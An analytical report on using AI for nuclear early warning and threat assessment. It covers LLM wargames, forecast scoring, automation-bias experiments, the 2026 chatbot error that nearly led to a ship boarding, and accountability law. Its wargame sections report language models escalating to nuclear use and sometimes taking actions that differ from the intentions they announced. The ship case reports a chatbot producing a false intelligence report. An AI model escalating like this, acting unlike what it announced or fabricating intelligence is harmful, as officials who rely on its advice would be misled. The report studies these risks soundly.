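American analysts did not use such a model, but they may also have misread Soviet intentions. In December 1983 the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'", according to a document published by the National Security Archive. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board later called those estimates overconfident and decided that at least some Soviet leaders had really feared war. The conclusion of the CIA's *A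 Cold War Conundrum* (1997) is titled "The War Scare Was for Real". Historians still disagree, and the National Security Archive (2015) quotes a description of their debate as "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". Anyone training or testing AI on this crisis would first have to decide which account of Soviet intentions was correct.

The Board recommended that analysts set out each plausible explanation and estimate how likely it was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would cause. In 1984, propaganda might have seemed the most likely explanation for Moscow's warnings, but dismissing a genuine fear of attack would have been the more dangerous mistake. AI could help analysts prepare such an assessment, which would give leaders more information than a single score.

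### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike VRYAN, a language model can reason about what an opponent believes and wants. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested this ability in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. All three companies have since released newer models.

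Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and random accidents sometimes made a nuclear action more severe than the model had chosen.

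| Result | How often it happened |
| --- | --- |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 95% of games |
| At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 95% of games |
| At least one side reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 76% of games |
| A player's action became all-out nuclear war | Three times: one by choice, two by accident |

Most headlines reported the 95 percent figure, but it may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne ranked the options by severity and placed threats to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike. If he counted everything at or above the limited strike as "use", as his scoring suggests, the 95 percent could include games in which a player made such a threat without firing a nuclear weapon.

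The models' forecasts matter more for threat assessment than their willingness to launch. Payne gave each option a hidden score, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. The 50-point margin is generous, because all the conventional options scored between 3 and 100. A player that always forecast a border incursion, which scored 50, would have been within the margin whenever its opponent made a conventional move.

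Some of the worst errors came as a deadline approached. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only 17 percent of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Its past restraint was therefore a poor guide to what it would do when about to lose. Human analysts can also make the mistake of relying on a foreign leader's past restraint.

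Two models also responded in opposite ways to the same warning. In the first-strike scenario, players received instructions stating that the enemy was preparing to attack and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". In one game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4. In another, Claude identified its briefing's caveat that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, with significant gaps. It began by returning its forces to their original positions, and eventually won. Officers consulting these models in a crisis might have received opposite advice.

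Claude's caution is encouraging, but its briefing had identified the gaps. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a language model cannot detect when relevant context is missing.

### How much the rules drove the escalation

The rules of Payne's games rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won. In games with deadlines, whoever held more territory at the end won. A player that was behind on the last turn therefore had little to lose by using nuclear weapons, unlike a real leader, who would risk losing their country.

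Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got different results with different rules. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article in War on the Rocks, describe a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They tried three versions:

| Version | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Players set their own goals | Nuclear demonstrations, but no war |
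| One side also received new tactical nuclear weapons | No demonstrations and no war |
| That side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons used |

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, did not name the models and gave no rates of nuclear use. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from Payne's list, so the goal may not explain the whole difference in results. League and Dawson acknowledge this and propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

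Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear wargames, suspect that the texts used to train the models also contribute. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they point out that much of the literature on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and that governments try to deter others by exaggerating their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Private doubts rarely appear in public texts. A model that learned about China mainly from Beijing's public threats might therefore mistake those threats for Beijing's plans. Intelligence agencies could add secret reports, but these may also be incomplete or deceptive.

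Stanford HAI's earlier *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reported some escalation by all five models it tested, in a game designed differently from Payne's. This makes Payne's rules less likely to be the only cause of the escalation in that game. But a model's tendency to escalate as a player does not prove that it would exaggerate an enemy's hostility as an analyst.

These games also don't show how officials would use a model's advice. Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI players provide information about the models, not about people. AI Frontiers adds that political leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. Payne does not claim that they would, but he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that models were already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". Researchers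 have to test officials with and without the advice to find out how much it changes their decisions.

Using AI to explore what an adversary might do, rather than predict what it will do, would avoid some of these problems. The research described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* takes this approach, using language models to study a possible war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. The researcher gives the models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames. If a model suggests a Chinese response that planners had overlooked, they can investigate it without relying on the model to estimate how likely it is.

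### Testing forecasts against real events

Peters's argument depends on whether AI predicts an adversary's behaviour better than people do. A fair test would give models and experienced analysts the same information about developing crises and record the probabilities they give before the outcomes are known. The questions would need clear answers and deadlines, for example "Will the troops on exercise go home by the end of the month?"

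Past crises would be less useful, because a model's training data may include how they ended. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They suggest changing historical scenarios step by step to see when a model stops repeating history.

Evaluators could grade the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. In Peters's example, if China answered with conventional attacks, the model's score would be:

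(0.68 − 1)² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.02² ≈ 0.15

If China did nothing, the score would be about 1.11. Someone who gave each of the four outcomes a 25 percent chance would score 0.75 whatever happened. A single forecast proves little, so evaluators would average the scores over many events.

Evaluators would also need to compare the results with a simple forecast that nothing will change. That forecast would usually score well, because most military exercises do not end in war, but it would miss every surprise attack. Evaluators should therefore report separately how often each forecaster missed an attack and how often it predicted one that never came.

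An AI's answers should also stay reasonably stable when only the wording of a question changes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed models' decisions. It also cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which tested nine models in a game where launching was always the winning move. Some of them recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An estimate of China's intentions should not depend on the language of the question, though the game cannot show which language gives better advice.

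Wargames with human players could test more directly how well AI models and analysts read intentions. Players would secretly record their plans each turn, including any bluffs, while the models and analysts saw only what a rival intelligence agency might see. Evaluators would then know what the players had intended, which is rarely possible in a real crisis. Players could also learn which signs the models relied on and try to deceive them.

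Real forecasts are also hard to score because leaders may act on them. If a warning led the United States to reinforce an ally and the enemy then called off its attack, the forecast would look like a false alarm. Evaluators could avoid this problem by scoring forecasts withheld from decision-makers.

If a model beat experienced analysts in these tests, Peters would have a strong case for using it on similar questions, such as whether a military exercise was cover for an invasion. The tests would be much less useful for judging his 2 percent chance of a nuclear attack on Hawaii, because there would still be no comparable events to check it against.

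## Whether officers would check the machine's advice

Even very good warning software would sometimes be wrong, and the crew using it would have to notice. They could err in two ways. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output too readily, and respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey ranked it among their top concerns. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. Someone with calibrated trust avoids both errors by relying on a system as much as its actual reliability warrants.

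In a warning centre, either failure could lead to a false alarm or a missed attack:

| Software's output | What is happening | Crew's mistake | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | Sunlight is reflecting off cloud | Passing the alarm up the chain | Automation bias |
| No attack | Missiles are in the air | Ignoring a faint radar track because no alarm sounded | Automation bias |
| Attack | Missiles are in the air | Dismissing the warning, or losing minutes rechecking it | Unwarranted distrust |
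| No attack | Sunlight is reflecting off cloud | Raising an alarm anyway | Unwarranted distrust |

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), researchers call it an error of commission when someone follows a machine's bad advice, and an error of omission when someone misses a problem the machine did not flag. Omissions may be harder to prevent in a warning centre, because nothing on the screen prompts the crew to look.

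Stanislav Petrov was right to doubt his computer in 1983, but distrusting a computer can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but they rejected that output under extreme stress, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

### What makes senior officers trust AI

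Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, tested which features of an AI system lead senior American officers to trust it. In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment, in which people rate many hypothetical options with randomly combined features. With enough ratings, a researcher can calculate how much each feature matters on its own.

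In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) had each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions randomly varied the platform, its purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed, the number of soldiers saved, its contribution to the mission, how it was regulated and which other country had adopted it. Nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, which produced more than 800 ratings. They were a convenience sample and do not represent the whole US military.

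The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.25 equals one point on the original scale.

| Change to the AI system | Average effect on trust |
| --- | --- |
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
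| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths lowered trust by more than one point on the original scale, while no other change in the table moved it by even half a point. Officers trusted AI about as much under international regulation (0.67) as under American regulation (0.66), so they may simply have wanted some regulation. Whether China or Russia had also adopted the technology made no clear difference to officers' trust, although STRATCOM's commanders cite competition as a reason to use AI.

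Warning software collects information, kills nobody directly and leaves the decision to people, all features that raised trust. Officers may therefore be inclined to trust it before they know how well it works. Their standards for accuracy might also need to be higher. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that have no human to hold accountable, but a missile classifier that was 95 percent accurate would mislabel one or two of every 30 launches.

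The officers in Lushenko's survey rated a technology used in a conventional war, not advice on whether a nuclear attack had begun, although he presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions. He suggests other researchers could add scenarios about deterrence, and acknowledges that a survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. He also measured stated trust, which may not predict behaviour, so an officer who says he distrusts AI might still accept its alarm in an emergency.

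Younger people may demand less of AI before they trust it. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

### How West Point cadets handled wrong advice

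In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues measured what people did with advice by having 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. The cadets had to compare the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

In each round, the cadet answered first. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

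The study measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill in the practice rounds. The study's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

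Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated than the public's. The cadets knew more about AI, and more of them disagreed than agreed that it was more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description hardly affected the public. However, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate, because the researchers had set the accuracy at random. The cadets responded sensibly to the label, but they might have responded the same way to one that overstated how much testing a warning system had undergone.

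Calibrated trust also means accepting good advice, and the evidence on that is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds, about the same as the public's 45.1 percent. The cadets' figure probably includes those who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The advice was right in only about half of those rounds, so the cadets would otherwise have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. Their experiment shows that cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but it does not show how often they rejected good advice that would have corrected a mistake.

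The cadets also followed human advice about as often as AI advice. Some of what the researchers counted as automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser.

The comparison also doesn't prove that West Point's teaching made the difference. Most of the public sample had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. The public sample got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, about the same as guessing, while the cadets got 77 percent. Horowitz, one of the researchers, thinks the study suggests that training could reduce automation bias, but he told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

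### Soldiers who preferred human advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, found more distrust of AI than deference to it in two larger experiments. Israeli researchers and an American colleague built a replica of an AI system used to select military targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

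Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. More detailed information closed this gap. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

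Reports from the war in Gaza suggested the opposite. According to a passage from the study that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security, many operators reportedly approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli AI targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these early reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main problem was the commanders' rules, which better-calibrated operators could not have fixed.

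The Israeli result may not apply to warning crews. Someone who doubts a targeting system can refuse the strike, which is safer for civilians, but a crew that doubts an AI alarm has no equally cautious option. The study also compared approval of AI and human intelligence, so it does not show which recommendations deserved approval. If the AI had picked the wrong building, a more persuasive display would have made the decision worse.

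*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by the Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes simulated battles in which participants chose whether to shoot, with or without AI software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in fairly simple situations, where people trusted what they could see. Warning crews can see a distant missile only through sensors and software, so they would have less reason to be confident in their own judgement.

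### A simulated nuclear crisis

The experiment closest to nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis. It tested 113 volunteers, only about a tenth of them connected to the military. The volunteers worked through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. They had 105 seconds in each to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system.

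After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the final crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

| Group | Struck first in the last crisis |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

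The groups were so small that the percentages represent only 3, 11 and 4 people. The thesis also had no group that received the same assessment from a human expert, so people may have been deferring to expertise in general. Warning crews also report attacks but do not order strikes. The results suggest that four correct assessments from an AI can persuade some people to follow it against the evidence in front of them, but the design is too limited to predict how many officers would do so.

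### How far these results reach

None of these experiments tested a trained warning crew with only minutes to judge a nuclear alarm, and newer work on nuclear command hasn't done so either. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper on how AI advice could push leaders towards escalation, is a theoretical analysis that draws on reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine.

Expertise is one reason to expect crews to do better than the volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on automation bias and found much weaker evidence of it, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer, while a warning crew has a very large one. But expertise is not full protection. The design of a display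 can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

It is also unclear whether time pressure would make crews defer more to the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes conflicting evidence on time pressure and suggests that its effect depends on the task.

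The reliability of the software may matter more. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The West Point experiment could not show this effect, because its advice was right only about half the time. In the easier rounds, cadets could have done well by ignoring it.

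Differences in the experiments' conditions help explain why their results disagree. Participants resisted AI when they could check its answer themselves or when acting on it would kill civilians, but were more likely to follow it when it had a record of being right. Good warning software would soon have such a record, because it would label thousands of launches correctly before making a serious mistake, and its answer would be hard to check during an attack. Automation bias therefore seems the greater danger for a crew with good software. Omissions are a particular worry because Kahn and colleagues had no way to test for them. A crew whose software had just produced several false alarms might instead rely on it too little, since *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop relying on a system.

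### Training with planted errors

Crews could practise with software that instructors had set up to make mistakes. An article in the law journal *JUSTICE* recommends combining procedural safeguards with simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally, and says the Israeli military does this. The undergraduate thesis offers some support for such training, because people who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake were no more likely to strike first than people who had no AI.

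However, the thesis tested only a final warning that was wrong, and the same lesson might have made participants ignore a correct one. Instructors would need to include real attacks that looked doubtful as well as false alarms that looked convincing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that tests of people who work with AI must score them both on catching its errors and on leaving its correct output alone. Otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

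Planted errors would also show how well crews check the software's advice. A crew that caught 59 in a row would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that it catches at least 95 percent of similar errors. At one planted error a week, the test would take a little over a year, which is far more practical than waiting for the software to make enough serious mistakes.

The exercise is hard to make realistic because crews who know they are in a simulator will probably check more carefully than on an ordinary night shift. Instructors could avoid this by planting errors in the live system, but planting simulated attacks there would risk another false alarm like the one in 1979. Minor errors, such as the wrong missile type for a test launch another country had announced, might be safe to plant if a supervisor could stop the report before it left the building.

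### Showing uncertainty and evidence

Software could display its confidence along with its answer. The West Point results suggest that trained people would use this information, since cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had a better testing record. Defense One reports that cadets were also more likely than the public to look at a tool's confidence indicators.

A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. If a classifier reports 90 percent confidence, engineers can check how often it is right at that level on ordinary launches, but not on nuclear attacks. A crew might therefore rely on the figure most during an apparent attack, when its accuracy is least certain. A display could warn the crew when an event is unlike anything in the software's training data.

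Explaining an AI's recommendations has had mixed results. The Israeli researchers found that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations of the recommendations. But according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Explanations also did no more for accuracy than showing the AI's answer and its confidence.

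*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when checking its answer was easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A warning crew could check the original infrared image against radar data in seconds, so showing them side by side, with a note that the radar had detected nothing, would be more useful than a paragraph about why the signal resembled a missile.

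CSET also recommends keeping display designs consistent, especially in systems that will need upgrades, and clearly explaining any necessary changes to existing users. Otherwise, after an update to the warning software, crews could easily rely on what colours or symbols meant in an old version.

### Judging before the machine does

Another approach is to make officers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance. Cadets in the West Point experiment always answered before seeing the AI's advice, which may partly explain why they followed so little bad advice. Because every participant answered first, the experiment could not measure how much this helped. Crews who saw the AI's label first might be easier to mislead.

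According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), mandatory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. For example, an officer who had just logged a signal as "sunlight" might be slower to accept the AI's correct warning of a missile.

Whether officers could examine the evidence before seeing the machine's advice would depend on how much time they had. If satellites detected a land-based missile with 25 minutes left, a crew could probably spare 30 seconds to look at the raw data before seeing the software's label. The crew could not spare that time if a radar detected a submarine-launched missile three minutes from the coast. In strategic warning, there is little reason not to ask analysts for their own estimate before showing them the software's.

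Each command post could also record what its own sensor feed showed before seeing the picture that AI had put together from all the feeds. This would preserve disagreements like the one that helped officers recognise the false alarm of June 1980.

### Keeping manual skills

All these remedies depend on crews who can still read sensor data themselves. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that people get better results with AI's help while becoming less able to work without it. Because its overall performance would be improving, a warning centre might not notice the decline until the software failed or an officer had to overrule it.

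Regular practice without AI is the obvious way to maintain crews' ability to assess missiles themselves. During a quiet shift, a crew could assess some missiles by hand while the software ran as a check. Wartime would bring too many launches for that, so crews would have to practise on recordings of busy days. Supervisors could track each crew's unaided accuracy over the years and add more practice if it fell.

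Practising without the software may not fully restore independent judgement. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* cites experiments in which people picked up an AI's biases and repeated them later when working alone. An officer who had spent years watching software dismiss a certain kind of faint signal might dismiss it too. New officers could learn to read the raw data before they used the software, but they would need instructors who had learned the same way. Once those instructors retired, the skill would be much harder to recover.

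## Who answers for a wrong assessment

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four anonymous sources and concerns intelligence, not missile warning, but the incident is still the clearest public example of an AI error about nuclear weapons getting past several people who could have stopped it.

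### How the false report spread

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, who asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot "fused together" public information and secret signals intelligence to reach its conclusion, according to CNN's account as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

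The officers who received the report believed it enough to plan an interception. According to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the use of AI and the mistake about the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, but in CNN's wording, that analyst had put the report together.

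CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the ship's destination is also unknown. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source. Boarding the ship would have been dangerous, but China might have protested rather than used force.

Humans were in the loop throughout. The analyst chose to send the report, and officers chose to act on it. The officials who finally checked the report prevented the boarding, which supports the view that human review can work. But they had time to go back to the underlying intelligence, and a missile warning crew might not.

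Accounts of the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, that February differ on whether people, old data or AI were at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed the analysts who compile target lists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that also found a fault in the databases. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Three Democratic senators cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated data. All three accounts could be partly right, since software can repeat an error that people failed to correct. In the ship case, the chatbot itself introduced the error.

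### How responsibility divides

In a nuclear assessment, responsibility would be spread across more people and organisations than in either case:

| Who | What they should answer for | Their partial excuse if the model is opaque |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst or duty officer | Checking the output and reporting it accurately | The software was usually right, and there was no way to see why it was wrong this time |
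| Warning commander | Judging whether the attack is real | The crew and the approved software agreed |
| Testing office | Finding out where the software fails | It tested an earlier version, or had no real attack to test on |
| Supplier | Building what it promised and disclosing known weaknesses | It had no access to the secret data and no control over how crews used the software |
| President | Deciding how to respond | Officers presented the attack as confirmed |

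The commander's responsibility is divided among NORAD, Space Command and STRATCOM. If an updated classifier mistook a space launch for a missile, each command could blame the others or the supplier.

Engineers can often trace a wrong answer from rule-based software to a particular rule and find out who wrote or approved it. If the answer came from an opaque model, they might prove it was wrong without learning whether the cause was poor training data, an unusual sensor reading or the latest update, and different people would be to blame in each case.

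Sharing responsibility can also weaken the checks. If three reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors and work independently, fewer than 1 percent of errors get past all of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent). If the second and third sign the report without checking it because they assume the first already has, 20 percent get through.

This problem predates AI. NORAD could never reproduce its 1979 false alarm, although the software was simple by modern standards. A commander who adopts a tool that nobody can explain is responsible for that choice, so the tool's opacity need not excuse anyone. According to The Decoder, Shanahan made a similar point about Minab when he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

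Accountability normally depends partly on punishing people after a mistake. After a nuclear war there might be no inquiry, and the threat of one would have little effect on an officer with three minutes to decide. The military therefore has to settle, before any alarm, who checks what, and near misses may be the only failures it can investigate.

### What US law and policy require

The president's sole authority to order nuclear use settles who makes the decision, but not who answers for the information behind it. Most of the written rules on human control also concern the decision or the weapon:

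| Text | Operative words | Status | Does it cover a wrong warning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Law, as a statement of policy | No, it covers carrying out the decision |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for steps "critical to informing and executing" the decision | Policy, reaffirmed in October 2025 | Yes, if the step counts as critical |
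| Pentagon directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Policy on autonomy in weapons | Not clearly |
| Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 | "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Not law as of 8 December 2026 | Only indirectly |

The Federation of American Scientists' memo, which quotes section 1638, argues that AI raises problems that keeping a human in the loop does not solve.

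The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next defense bill on 10 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would also require that people be able to supervise and stop the systems it covers, and that the military keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

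These rules suit drones better than warning centres. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. A program that alerts a crew to incoming missiles fits that definition poorly, even though its output could lead to far more deaths than a drone strike. Congress could add nuclear warning and assessment to the systems covered.

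The committee's ban on AI launch decisions still had no legal force as of 8 December. By mid-October the full House had passed its own bill, but the Senate text was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, was still a bill.

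The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 deals more with managing AI than with nuclear decisions. It became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The Institute for Law & AI lists among its main provisions a steering committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models. Section 6602 may be more useful for tracing a wrong assessment. It requires the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to track how well AI systems perform and to document their limitations, the origins of their data and continuing tests, according to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. But the rule was written for intelligence agencies, so it might not cover a chatbot used by a military command, as in the ship case.

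Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to spread AI quickly. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aimed to give leading models to three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels", The Jerusalem Post reports. The Pentagon's principles still require AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. But CNN found that different organisations used different systems and safety procedures, and Schuler said there was no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The analyst in the ship case may therefore have made a serious mistake without breaking a clear rule.

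Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons blamed the administration for putting speed ahead of governance. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they criticised the revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on AI in national security. They wanted standards strong enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No process can guarantee that, just as none can keep human errors out of every report. A more practical rule would require a person to check the original evidence for any claim that could prompt military action against a nuclear-armed state.

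### Dependence on suppliers

A warning commander can order a crew to check its work, but has less control over the company that builds the model. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled its contract with the company and turned to OpenAI. The three senators called the Pentagon's treatment of an unnamed AI company "harassment".

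No public evidence shows that either company's models are used to assess missile launches. If a supplier dispute did affect warning software, switching models could introduce different mistakes. The old model might mistake sunlit clouds for missiles, while its replacement might handle clouds well but misread an unfamiliar rocket. Crews would need to return to the older software until testers had examined the replacement.

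Responsibility is harder to trace when one company's model runs inside another's product. Claude was allegedly used in the American operation in Venezuela through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Anthropic said it could not comment on any specific operation but that all uses had to comply with its policies. If a similar system failed in a warning centre, the model's developer might blame how another company had connected the model to the sensors, and that company might blame the model.

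Military leaders reasonably object to supplier restrictions, because a company should not be able to disable part of a warning system during a crisis. But the supplier may know about weaknesses that the buyer does not, and it has less reason to disclose them if it could lose the contract by doing so. A contract could address both concerns by guaranteeing that an approved version keeps working, barring unannounced updates, and requiring the supplier to report any serious fault it finds. It could also give investigators access to the model and its training records, so that trade secrets do not stop them from finding the cause of an error.

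In Section 1532 of the 2026 act, Congress barred the Pentagon from using AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, AI Law Wiki reports. The ban reduces the risk of foreign sabotage but does not settle who is responsible when an American supplier's model is wrong.

### Whether the proposed remedies would work

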